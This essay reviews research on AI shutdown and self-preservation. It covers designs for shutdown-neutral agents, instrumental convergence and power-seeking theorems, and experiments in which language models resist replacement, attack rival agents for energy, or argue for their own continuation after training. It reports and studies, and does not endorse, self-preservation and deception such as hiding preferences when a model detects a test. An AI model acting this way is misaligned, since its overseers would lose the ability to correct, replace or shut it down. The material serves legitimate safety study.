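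Armstrong's method removes the robot's motive to influence whether it is shut down by changing its utilities, and leaves its probabilities alone. The robot can be 90 per cent sure that the button will be pressed at noon and still plan its afternoon. It needs a model of shutdown to calculate the compensating term, which depends on what would happen with and without shutdown. Armstrong warns that the calculation may fail if the agent becomes certain of the outcome, because it must then estimate the value of a world it considers impossible. He therefore suggests tying the outcome to something like a quantum measurement, which the agent can't predict however much it learns.

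Compensation can also give the agent a bad reason to study the button. Thornley describes the problem of "managing the news", in which an agent arranges for the button to be pressed when there is bad news. Suppose a parcel has a 50% chance of being broken, and the robot gets a colleague to open it and press the button only if it is broken. The parcel is then always intact when the button isn't pressed, and in some versions of the design the robot gets the same credit when it is pressed. The robot would need to understand the colleague and the button quite well to arrange this, but doing so wouldn't make parcels any less likely to break.

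The robot still has a reason to learn about the stairs, as long as $X$ is a press of the button and not a fall, and that reason may even be stronger. Suppose tomorrow's deliveries are worth 0.5 and there is an 80 per cent chance of a shutdown tonight. An ordinary robot values those deliveries at 0.1, while the compensated robot values them at the full 0.5 because it plans as if nobody will press the button. In the earlier staircase example, this raises the value of knowing the state of the stairs from 0.09 to 0.13, so if an inspection reduces the robot's reward by 0.1, only the compensated robot inspects them.

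### Learning rules that disregard interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied a milder event than shutdown, in which people interrupt a robot during training and then let it continue. The robot may learn to avoid the places where people interrupt it. Thornley and colleagues report that Q-learning and a modified version of SARSA, another learning rule, do not have this problem.

Both rules estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward the robot can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, the robot moves its estimate a little towards a target:

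$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{SARSA: } r+\gamma\, Q(s',a').$$

In SARSA, $a'$ is the action that comes next, so if a person overrides the robot, the forced action enters the estimate. Q-learning uses the best available next action, whether or not the robot gets to take it. So Q-learning still converges on the policy that would be best without interruptions, as long as they leave the robot enough chances to try everything. SARSA can do the same if its target uses the action the robot would have chosen for itself.

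For example, suppose a delivery by the stairs is worth 1 and one by the corridor is worth 0.8, but half the time a technician on the landing overrides the robot and sends it back with nothing. If we ignore the discount, SARSA values the landing at 0.5, so the robot learns to use the corridor. Q-learning values the landing at 1, so the robot keeps trying the stairs. Its estimates are right for trips the technician doesn't interrupt, but they don't reflect how often he intervenes.

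Unlike the technician's interruption, a broken stair changes where the robot's own action leads. Both rules account for that, so a robot can learn to disregard the technician and still avoid the stair. But this depends on how engineers carry out the interruption. If they ended the episode whenever the robot reached the landing, the shutdown would look like a consequence of going there, and Q-learning would teach the robot to stay away.

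Thornley and colleagues point out that a safe learning rule ensures only that training never rewards the robot for avoiding interruption. The robot might still learn to resist in situations unlike its training. The guarantee also doesn't cover policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly and are common in modern systems. In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues tested two methods in a small simulated grid. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed interruptions, while a policy-gradient method called A2C learned to resist them.

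### Deferring to people out of uncertainty

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proposed the off-switch game, a design that gives an agent more to learn about. Neth (2025) explains it in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice, do nothing, or propose the booking and let her decide. Rob wants only what is best for Alice but doesn't know what that is. He thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60.

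If Rob books the hotel without asking Alice, the average value is 10. If he asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that she approves, and then the hotel is worth 30 on average. If she refuses, which in the game amounts to switching him off, the value is zero. Asking is therefore worth $0.6 \times 30 = 18$, so Rob has a reason to leave Alice in control.

Rob doesn't value staying on for its own sake, but he has a strong reason to learn what Alice wants, and he learns something about it when she presses the switch. Thorstad (2026) similarly argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent should treat a request to shut down as credible evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic. Many agents would then want to shut down, provided they care about the catastrophe.

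As Rob learns what Alice wants, however, he has less reason to leave her the switch. If he comes to think that the hotel's value lies between −10 and 90, booking it without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. His gain from asking has fallen from 8 to 0.5, and it would disappear if he were certain that she would like the hotel.

Neth has two objections to the claim that such agents will always defer. First, it assumes that the agents value learning. Good's theorem supports this only for agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it. An agent that isn't sure it will update correctly can also have good reason to refuse free information. The delivery robot may do better not to read a report on the stairs if it suspects it would draw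 the wrong conclusion from it.

Neth expects advanced AI systems to have such doubts, because exact updating takes too much computation and because a machine that knows it is a physical object will realise it can malfunction. A robot whose self-model would protect it from falling anvils might therefore be less inclined to learn. But a survival drive wouldn't remove these doubts, so the objection doesn't favour mortal agents.

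The second objection is that people may lie, deceive themselves or be misheard, so their answers may mislead. With the hotel's value between −10 and 90, Neth calculates that Rob should book without asking if there is more than about a 1.2 per cent chance that Alice's answer is the opposite of what she wants. Rob still wants to hear her answer, but as evidence for a decision he makes himself. An agent can therefore be keen to learn from people and still not let them switch it off.

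### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley starts from a difficulty with ordinary preferences. Suppose the delivery robot prefers a long trajectory with two deliveries to an equally long one with one delivery. If it is exactly indifferent between a short trajectory and the long one-delivery trajectory, it must prefer the long two-delivery trajectory to the short one, which can give it a reason to delay shutdown. If it is instead indifferent between the short trajectory and the long two-delivery trajectory, it must prefer the short one to the long one-delivery trajectory, and it may have a reason to hasten shutdown.

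This follows if the robot's preferences are complete, meaning that whenever it has no preference between two options, the slightest improvement to one of them would create a preference. People's preferences aren't always complete. In Thornley's example, someone may have no preference between working as an accountant and working as a clown, and still have none if either salary rises by a dollar. He calls this a preferential gap. Under his proposal, preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), the robot has such a gap between any two trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad either one is. It still prefers two deliveries to one when the trajectories are the same length.

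Real decisions usually involve chances of several lengths, so Thornley adds a second principle, Timestep Dominance. The agent compares two options separately for each time at which shutdown might come. If one option has at least as high an average at every such time, and a higher one at some time, the agent prefers it. He illustrates this with an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone or spend its first step blocking it:

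| | Shutdown at step 2 | Shutdown at step 3 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 90% chance, total of 1 | 10% chance, total of 3 | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 10% chance, total of 0 | 90% chance, total of 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent blocks the button because the overall average is higher. But leaving the button alone gives a higher total no matter when the shutdown comes, so an agent that follows Timestep Dominance leaves it alone. Thornley thinks resisting shutdown always gives a lower total for any given shutdown time, because it takes time or energy that the agent could have spent on its goal. He calls an agent neutral if it never gives anything up to make one length of time before shutdown more likely than another.

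The agent can still be patient. Suppose it can earn either 1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and 10 at every later step. The first option is better if shutdown comes at step 2, and the second is better if it comes later, so neither dominates the other. Thornley suggests that the agent could then choose the undominated option with the highest overall average.

With that additional rule, a neutral agent still has a reason to predict its shutdown. If shutdown is equally likely at step 2 or step 3, investing gives 0 or 10, an average of 5. If the agent knew the time beforehand, it would take the 1 when shutdown was at step 2 and invest when it was at step 3, for an average of 5.5. The knowledge is worth 0.5 to this agent, but it would be worth nothing to one with Armstrong's compensating term.

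A neutral agent does not care how its behaviour affects when it is shut down. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn 1 in its first step by working or 2 by stealing. If it steals, there is a 99 per cent chance that people shut it down at step 2, compared with 1 per cent if it works. If it is not shut down then, it earns 1 per step until it is shut down at step 100. Working earns about 98 on average and stealing about 3, but for any given shutdown time stealing earns 1 more than working, so the agent steals. It would steal whatever the probabilities of shutdown were, so it has no reason to learn that stealing makes people more likely to shut it down.

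Thornley accepts this recklessness as a drawback of the design. The same payoffs could describe a choice between disabling the shutdown button and getting on with work. An agent that cares only about how much money it makes at each step would treat the two choices alike, so it can't avoid stealing in one case without also disabling the button in the other. His remedy is to shut the agent down and retrain it so that stealing itself counts against it. If theft earns 0 in the first step, honest work dominates, and the agent has a reason to learn what counts as theft.

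A neutral agent also has no reason to notice its shutdown button. Thornley imagines one that builds a lemonade stand in the best spot for customers and unintentionally covers the button, so nobody can press it. He hopes designers can prevent such accidents, and expects they would have to train the agent separately to repair a broken button.

### Training an agent to be neutral

If an agent always chooses the longer of two trajectories, Thornley counts that as a preference for length. The training therefore tries to make the choice of length random while keeping the rest of the behaviour effective. The agent plays the same short task many times without remembering its earlier attempts, and earns less for a length it has often chosen. Thornley and colleagues call this DReST, for discounted reward for same-length trajectories. The reward on attempt $i$ is

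$$\lambda^{\,n-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m},$$

where $c$ is the value of the coins the agent collects, $m$ is the most it could have collected in a trajectory of that length, $n$ is how often it has chosen that length before, and $k$ is the number of lengths available.

With $\lambda = 0.9$ and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long one four times in a row can earn at most $0.9^2 = 0.81$ if it chooses it again, but up to $0.9^{-2}$, about 1.23, if it switches. It can't deliberately alternate, because it doesn't remember its previous choices. Thornley and colleagues prove that its best policy is to choose between the lengths at random with equal probability, and then collect as much as it can in the time it has.

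Thornley expects such an agent to let a real shutdown happen rather than choose at random whether to resist it. He argues that sensible agents don't spend resources to change the odds between options they would choose between at random. For example, if a robot fetching coffee is equally willing to take either of two identical cups, it would waste money by bribing the barista for the left one. Training for competence should discourage such bribes, and he expects the agent to apply the same lesson to shutdown.

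In the first experiments, Thornley and colleagues trained agents in small grids containing coins and a button that delayed shutdown. In one grid, an attempt lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed the button. The best coin it could reach was worth 2 in the short attempt and 3 in the long one. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coins that the agent collected, given the length it chose:

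$$\text{usefulness} = \sum_l P(l)\,\frac{\text{average coins collected in length } l}{\text{most coins possible in length } l}.$$

Neutrality was the entropy of an agent's choice of length, which is 1 bit if the agent chooses two lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The agents learned to be useful and neutral, and didn't need many more attempts than ordinary agents to learn to collect coins effectively.

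Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then applied the method to larger networks and to language models. They later found that the order of the options had influenced some of the language models' answers, and reran those experiments. The new results appeared in October 2026 in an updated summary, *Towards shutdownable agents*. It gives these average scores for networks in grids they hadn't seen in training:

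| Training method | Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C | DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The ordinary agents did better in the grids they had trained on, but the neutral agents did better in new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept the neutral agents from fitting their training grids too closely. If so, some other source of randomness might have helped the ordinary agents as much. Or the neutral agents may have done better in new grids because a neutral agent has to find the best route for each length, while an agent that always chooses one length can ignore the other.

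Neither measure shows whether an agent has learned a world model. A high usefulness score shows that an agent collects coins well, but Cullen and colleagues didn't test whether it could predict the results of actions it hadn't taken. The score also leaves out the reward an agent gives up by being neutral, which Thorstad emphasises. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 3, a perfectly neutral agent averages 2.5 and one that always presses the delay button gets 3, yet both have a usefulness of 1. If the coin in the long attempt were worth 100, the averages would be 51 and 100, and both scores would still be 1. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure isn't usefulness in the everyday sense, and plan to test that separately.

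The language models had even less to learn, because the prompts included all the consequences. Each model chose when it would be shut down and whether to deliver the better or worse of two pieces of work. After DReST training, four models with between 8 and 20 billion parameters scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on neutrality and almost perfectly on usefulness.

A harder test let the models make a late shutdown more likely by doing worse work. In one example, a model would write a legal summary that scored 3 if shutdown came early and 9 if it came late. If it spent time making a late shutdown more likely, the summary would score only 1 or 7. This raised the average score from 5.1 to 5.5, even though the summary was worse at either shutdown time. After ordinary training, Qwen3-14B, one of the four models, made this kind of trade in 87 per cent of its answers, compared with 68 per cent after DReST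 training. For the other three models, the figure after DReST training was between 66 and 93 per cent. DReST training moved every model in the intended direction, but all four still accepted worse work to delay shutdown most of the time.

### An agent that can't plan over its own existence

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, a preprint by a single author, goes further and argues that a safe superintelligence must not value its own continuation at all. Take two states of the world, $s$ and $s'$, that differ only in whether the agent is operating. If $U$ is the agent's utility and $G$ measures how well it achieves its goal, existential indifference means that

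$$U(s)-U(s')=G(s)-G(s').$$

A delivery robot that values its survival only as a means of delivering its parcels is already existentially indifferent by this definition, and it has good reason to learn about the stairs. It might also resist shutdown. Mao gives the example of an AI whose goal is to preserve human knowledge, and accepts that this AI may resist a shutdown that would be bad for that goal.

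Mao therefore adds a constraint that bars the agent from using "I continue to exist" as a variable in its planning. This could impair the agent's reasoning far more. The delivery robot avoids a broken stair because a fall would destroy it, and it could then deliver nothing. Under the constraint, it can't use its own destruction as a step in that reasoning. It might still learn from records that parcels taken up a certain staircase don't arrive, but without the reason, it would be poorly prepared for a rotten floor or an open lift shaft.

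Mao admits that the constraint has a loophole and leaves open how to close it. A capable agent could plan for "task continuity" or "resource availability" and protect itself under another name. One solution Mao considers is to forbid any planning variable that changes with whether the agent is operating, whatever the variable is called. But that would rule out the robot's battery charge and whether the parcel arrives, and a robot that couldn't take either into account could hardly deliver anything.

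Designers may not need to keep an agent from thinking about its end. Mao distinguishes modelling the future from valuing one's own place in it, and several of the systems described earlier can do the first without the second. AIXI and Dreamer, for example, can predict an ending whether their rewards make them avoid it or seek it. The neutral agents in the grids also take their end into account, since they go for a different coin depending on whether they have delayed shutdown.

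The human evidence is less reassuring. Mao models the design on the suicidal state of mind, without the suffering. The psychologist Edwin Shneidman described how people in that state can no longer picture alternative futures, and a machine with the same limitation would have a serious defect in its world model. Mao replies that a machine designed from the start without any attachment to its own future has nothing that can break down in this way. That is plausible, but Mao's experiments don't test it. Mao scored the language of 600 texts written by AI models and found that training on 500 synthetic examples shifted that language in the intended direction. How calmly a model writes about its end is weak evidence of how well it predicts or plans. Mao also warns that a system could learn to sound indifferent while still preferring to continue.

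### Indifferent to the switch, careful on the stairs

A robot can be indifferent to its off-switch and still careful on the stairs, as long as the indifference doesn't also cover falls. Suppose an engineer applied Armstrong's compensating term to everything that could stop the robot, including falls. The robot would then value a broken staircase as much as a sound one. It would always take the stairs and never inspect them, even if it could predict which stair would break.

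Thornley avoids this by measuring a trajectory's length up to the moment someone presses the button. A wrecked robot's trajectory continues until then, though the robot earns nothing more. In his example, a robot wants to cross a road, and someone will press its button at step 6 whatever happens. If it crosses at once, it has an even chance of earning 1 in each of five steps or being hit by a car and earning only 1 in total, so it averages 3. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it loses one step and earns 4. Both options have the same length, so the robot chooses the one with the higher average and waits. It also has a reason to look for cars, because if it knew whether one would hit it, it could wait only when necessary and average 4.5.

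But people would probably switch off a wrecked robot. Suppose they press its button at step 3, while a robot that gets across safely still runs until step 6. Suppose also that a robot that waits has some small chance of a shutdown at step 3. The totals are now as follows, ignoring the small chance that people switch off an undamaged robot that has crossed at once:

| | Shutdown at step 3 | Shutdown at step 6 |
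|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 1 | 5 |
| Wait | 1 | 4 |

If the robot crosses at once, it lasts until step 6 only if no car hits it, so its total there is 5. Crossing at once is now as good as waiting in one column and better in the other, so under Timestep Dominance the robot should cross, even though the overall average for crossing is still only 3. It would cross even after a free warning that a car was coming, as long as it still had some chance of getting through. In this case, indifference to the off-switch removes the robot's reason to learn about a physical danger, and the same would happen with a staircase that might be unsafe.

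Engineers could prevent this by not pressing a wrecked robot's shutdown button until the scheduled time. They could also use Thornley's remedy for theft and penalize the robot directly for damage. If the penalty for a collision is even 0.1, crossing at once is worse than waiting when shutdown comes at step 3, so neither option dominates. The robot then compares the overall averages, 2.95 for crossing and 4 for waiting, and waits.

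The robot also has to know what counts as shutdown. Thornley's rule makes it indifferent to the button but willing to give something up to avoid being disabled in other ways, which is why it watches for cars. Read literally, the rule treats being unplugged like being hit by a car. If the button failed and somebody reached for the power cable, the robot would have a reason to stop them.

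## Does a good world model produce self-preservation instead?

Many AI safety researchers expect a capable machine to work out that it can't achieve its goals once it is switched off. If they are right, the mortality argument reverses cause and effect, because the machine would protect itself as a result of what it had already learned about the world.

### From a goal to self-protection

In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a 2008 lecture, Steve Omohundro (2009) imagines a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Being turned off is a very bad outcome by the robot's own standards, because it then plays no more chess. Omohundro expects the robot to resist, copy itself onto other machines and take resources, although no programmer gave it a survival drive.

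Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) generalises this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One is self-preservation, which helps whenever an agent can do more for its goal by still being around later. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it more briefly as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, 2026).

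Bostrom adds that software able to copy itself easily may have no reason to protect any particular machine it runs on, as long as something with the same goal survives. He also dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but we wouldn't call those reasons a drive.

The argument depends on what the agent can predict. Suppose the delivery robot has time to deliver ten more parcels, but a technician is coming to switch it off after the fourth. It could keep the technician out by locking the door, which would take as long as one delivery. If the robot understands what the technician will do, it expects to deliver four parcels with the door open and nine with it locked, so it locks the door. A robot that has the same goal but doesn't know what the switch does expects to deliver ten with the door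 open and nine with it locked, so it leaves the door alone. Bostrom thinks agents become more likely to recognise such reasons to preserve themselves as they become more intelligent.

Omohundro also gives a reason for an agent to learn about itself that has nothing to do with dying. A machine that can rewrite its own software could permanently improve or ruin its performance, so he expects it to study itself carefully before changing anything. The mortality argument also requires an agent to model itself, but Omohundro's machine does so to play better chess.

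### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this reasoning into mathematics. They define an agent's power in a state $s$ as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the highest total reward the agent could earn under $R$, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. The formula leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction at the front scales the result to a single step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, because it receives that one state's reward at every step, and that reward is 1/2 on average. A robot that can settle in either of two rooms has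 a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. Unlike empowerment, which measures how many outcomes an agent can control, this formula measures how useful its options are for different goals.

Their main result is that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Suppose the delivery robot's reward depends only on its end state, which can be switched off or in any of three rooms. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. Being off has the highest reward in 6 of them, so avoiding shutdown is best in the other 18. With ten rooms, avoiding shutdown would be best in ten cases out of eleven. The proof uses this kind of symmetry, in which a running agent's options include a copy of the options a switched-off agent has.

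However, the result is only a count of reward functions and doesn't account for which ones people would choose. An engineer who rewards the robot only for being off has picked one of the 6 exceptions, and the robot will switch itself off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the general point that such theorems describe tendencies across possible goals, not facts about any particular agent.

The theorem also assumes a finite environment and an agent that follows the best possible policy. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent that learns its goal in training is also likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But as *The Veto Variable* notes, Turner has also argued that trained systems don't optimise reward, and nobody knows yet whether today's leading models represent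 shutdown as something to avoid.

The theorem assumes an optimal agent, which behaves as if it knew where its actions led. A robot that didn't know which corridor led to the technician would be as likely to walk into a shutdown as anywhere else. Avoiding shutdown also requires foresight. In Turner and colleagues' example, the tendency to avoid the terminal state disappears if the agent cares only about its next step.

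### Which comes first?

Geoffrey Hinton made the same case in 2026, when Quanta Magazine asked him whether the language model Claude has a survival instinct. He replied that even if nobody gives a sufficiently intelligent agent the goal of surviving, it "will derive this goal" from the goals people did give it.

To derive self-preservation as an instrumental goal, an agent must already know that it runs on something that can stop, that people can stop it, and that its task would then remain unfinished. Because this kind of self-preservation begins only once the agent knows these things, it cannot be a precondition for having a world model.

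Self-preservation could still improve the model later. Once the robot knows about the switch, it has a reason to find out who uses it and when. The point about order doesn't apply to a survival drive that evolution or an engineer built in from the start, since an animal can flinch from danger before it understands the danger.

Quanta Magazine also reports an objection from Ezequiel Di Paolo, who thinks that caring about survival has to come first. He imagines a robot that loses its skills if it doesn't practise them but overheats if it does. It would care about everything it did, and might ask to put off a task until tomorrow. In his view, a machine that treated survival as one of the steps towards fetching coffee would not really care about surviving.

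But this doesn't show that an AI needs a survival drive to learn a world model. If Hinton is right, self-preservation results from what an AI has already learned. If Di Paolo is right, today's AI systems have no real concern for their survival, so the ones that have learned useful world models did so without it.

### Natural selection or domestication?

Others expect machines to become selfish by evolving. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that competition between AI systems could make the most influential ones selfish. He thinks AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents.

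The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that dog breeding also meets these conditions, yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by keeping aggressive ones from reproducing. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decided what to build when they made GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other models in the wild and copying itself. People can also redesign a system completely or borrow an idea from a rival, which blind selection can't do. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that people select AI systems for being useful, which tends to make them submissive and even sycophantic.

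Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated machines can be dangerous. People breed fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. If AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision, they would "go feral", and blind selection might then produce the selfish machines that Hendrycks fears.

*The Selfish Machine* explicitly sets instrumental convergence aside, and the two views mostly address different questions. Boudry and Friederich ask whether selection will make machines value their own existence regardless of what their designers want, while Omohundro and Bostrom ask what a machine will do to achieve some other goal. Even if engineers bred all selfishness out of the delivery robot, it might still lock the door so that it could finish its round.

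The views overlap on deception. Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an AI system which understood how people select AIs might hide its selfishness from them. They answer that the objection is nearly circular, because the system would have to be selfish already. But a machine could also hide an unselfish plan, such as staying switched on to deliver more parcels, if it expected people to stop it. They accept that their argument doesn't exclude every kind of deception.

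In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry argues against instrumental convergence by observing that no chess program resists being switched off when it is about to win. That is true, but a chess program's model contains only the board, and Omohundro would not expect the program to protect a plug that its model doesn't include. Omohundro's chess robot is different because its model also includes the room it is in.

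Boudry's better argument is that evolved creatures have lasting goals that apply in every context, while engineers can give a machine conditional ones, such as doing a task only while it is running and subject to further instructions. The first condition alone doesn't remove the incentive to keep running, because a robot that earns a point for every parcel it delivers while running will still earn more if it runs for longer. The second condition matters more, as does his suggestion of cutting the reward to zero for any resistance. Designs that remove the incentive to resist are attempts to make such conditions precise, but they have their own difficulties.

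Selecting agents for usefulness may also make them less obedient. Chin points out that an agent that gives up at the first setback is useless for long projects, so people want agents that persist. The same persistence could lead an agent to treat a shutdown as another setback to overcome.

The disagreement is about which goals machines will have. Boudry is probably right that intelligence alone doesn't create a wish to survive, but Omohundro and Bostrom's argument requires only a lasting goal and a good model of the situation.

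### Language models in a world where they can die

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) puts language models in control of agents on a simulated 30-by-30 grid. The simulation is based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for resources. At each step, a language model receives a description of its agent's surroundings and chooses the agent's next action. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and a square with food provides 50. Agents can also share energy, kill others for theirs, or use 150 units to reproduce.

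The models looked for food even though the instructions didn't tell them to survive. The instructions did say that an agent dies if its energy drops below zero, and each prompt asked the model to describe its "thoughts and feelings". In an early test, the models collected two to three times as much energy when the program listed the coordinates of nearby objects instead of drawing a map with text characters. The danger of starving was the same in both versions, so the improvement came from the format of the information.

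Masumori and Ikegami then set up a conflict between survival and a task. They told the agents to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The path was safe in one version, but in the other the treasure lay beyond a poison zone, and the instructions warned that an agent stepping into it would "die soon". The table shows how often the models complied.

| Model | Safe route | Route through poison |
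|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% |

The paper doesn't state how many times each model tried. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so there may have been only six attempts per model in each version. We can learn little about survival from GPT-4o-mini's result, since the model failed half the time even when nothing threatened it.

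Instrumental convergence doesn't easily explain the refusals. The agents' only assigned goal was the treasure, and they had nothing to do afterwards. An agent that reasoned purely from this goal should cross the poison if it expects to reach the treasure before it dies, as the three most obedient models did. The models that turned back may have given some weight to staying alive, but the phrase "die soon" in the warning also leaves open that they expected the poison to kill them on the way, or that they took the warning as a hint not to enter.

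In another experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash did so in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials.

The researchers repeated this experiment, though not the treasure task, with one extra sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 50, and according to the paper's table, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 50 to zero. (The text of the paper describes the Flash result the other way round.)

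Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's change suggests that its attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct rather than a strategy for playing games. The change could equally mean that the model was continuing a story, since the extra sentence made the prompt read less like the start of a tale about starving creatures and more like the rules of a game. The researchers' own explanation of the behaviour is similar. They think the models absorbed reasoning about survival by learning to predict human writing, which is full of it.

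### Goals, imitation or unclear instructions?

In other studies, language models facing shutdown or replacement have sometimes acted to prevent it, though Chin notes that researchers designed these tests to provoke such behaviour. Chin attributes the results to reasoning from goals, while Boudry thinks the models are playing the part that the scenario suggests. Rajamanoharan and Nanda argue that one such result may come from conflicting instructions that made it unclear what people wanted. Training that rewards only correct final answers to maths and coding problems may also teach a model to get around obstacles, including a shutdown.

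Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, designed a test that helps to separate these explanations. They ask a language model twice whether a company should replace its deployed AI system with a candidate that scores up to 5 percentage points better on average in standard tests. The model plays the deployed system the first time and the candidate the second time. The scores are the same both times, so a consistent adviser would give the same answer. The researchers count how often the model advises against the switch as the deployed system but in favour of it as the candidate.

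Each of 23 models was tested on 1,000 such scenarios. Thirteen contradicted themselves in this way more than 40 per cent of the time. When playing the deployed system, they invented drawbacks to switching that they dismissed when playing the candidate. The rate wasn't closely tied to ability. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar scores on a difficult science test (90 and 83 per cent), but GPT-5.2 contradicted itself 61 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 3.5 per cent of the time.

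Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to judge the same scores from an outsider's position, to check whether they were arguing for whichever side they were on. Models in the candidate's role usually gave the same advice as they did as outsiders, but the most biased models often gave different advice in the deployed system's role. So most of the distortion came from resisting replacement.

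The researchers then changed the prompt for Qwen3-30B, testing one version that answers directly and one that reasons first:

| Added to the prompt | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will also give its answer | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
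| The model should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Reasoning cut the rate by more than half, which counts against the idea that the models worked out a need to survive. If they had, more reasoning should have made them more likely to find it, as Bostrom predicts for more intelligent agents. Two other models also became less biased when they reasoned more. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model separate the comparison of scores from the role it is playing. But they also warn that a model that reasons may detect that it is being tested and hide its preference. The drop after the words "This is an evaluation" is consistent with that, although the reasoning version's results varied so much between runs that the smaller differences in its column may be noise.

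Unclear instructions explain part of the result. Telling the model to accept replacement nearly eliminated the bias in the reasoning version but left it at 32 per cent in the non-reasoning version. A model that still contradicts itself after a clear instruction isn't just confused about what people want, though it may be bad at following instructions.

A low score doesn't prove good judgement either. When the researchers used real test results and each model's real name, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some that had done worse on those tests.

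*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence for imitation. The researchers trained models on written answers that treat the model's continued operation as worth preserving. One answer says that the model isn't alive in the biological sense, but that shutting it down would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. Another AI system then questioned the trained models in 36 new scenarios, for up to eight turns each. The models argued for their own continuation there too, and in one example a judge scored this behaviour 8 out of 10 for clear advocacy without refusal or deception. So a model can learn to defend its existence from examples, without being in any danger. Ordinary training text contains plenty of such examples, but this experiment can't show how much they contributed to the same behaviour in other models.

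Imitation and role-play explain more of the behavior in these tests than reasoning from goals does. That may change with agents that work on one project for weeks and understand their situation well, because they would have more to lose from a shutdown and be more likely to notice one coming.

On any of these explanations, the models had already learned about food, poison and software upgrades in training, before anyone placed them in a scenario where they could die or lose their job. Their parameters stayed fixed during the Sugarscape and upgrade experiments, so protecting themselves could not have improved what they had learned in training. An agent that stayed alive longer could at most collect more observations, and in Sugarscape its notes lasted only three steps.

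No evidence so far shows that becoming self-preserving has improved any language model's world model. Researchers could test for this by training one copy of a model to defend its existence and another on equally varied text about something else. They could then compare how well each copy learns the rules of an unfamiliar environment.
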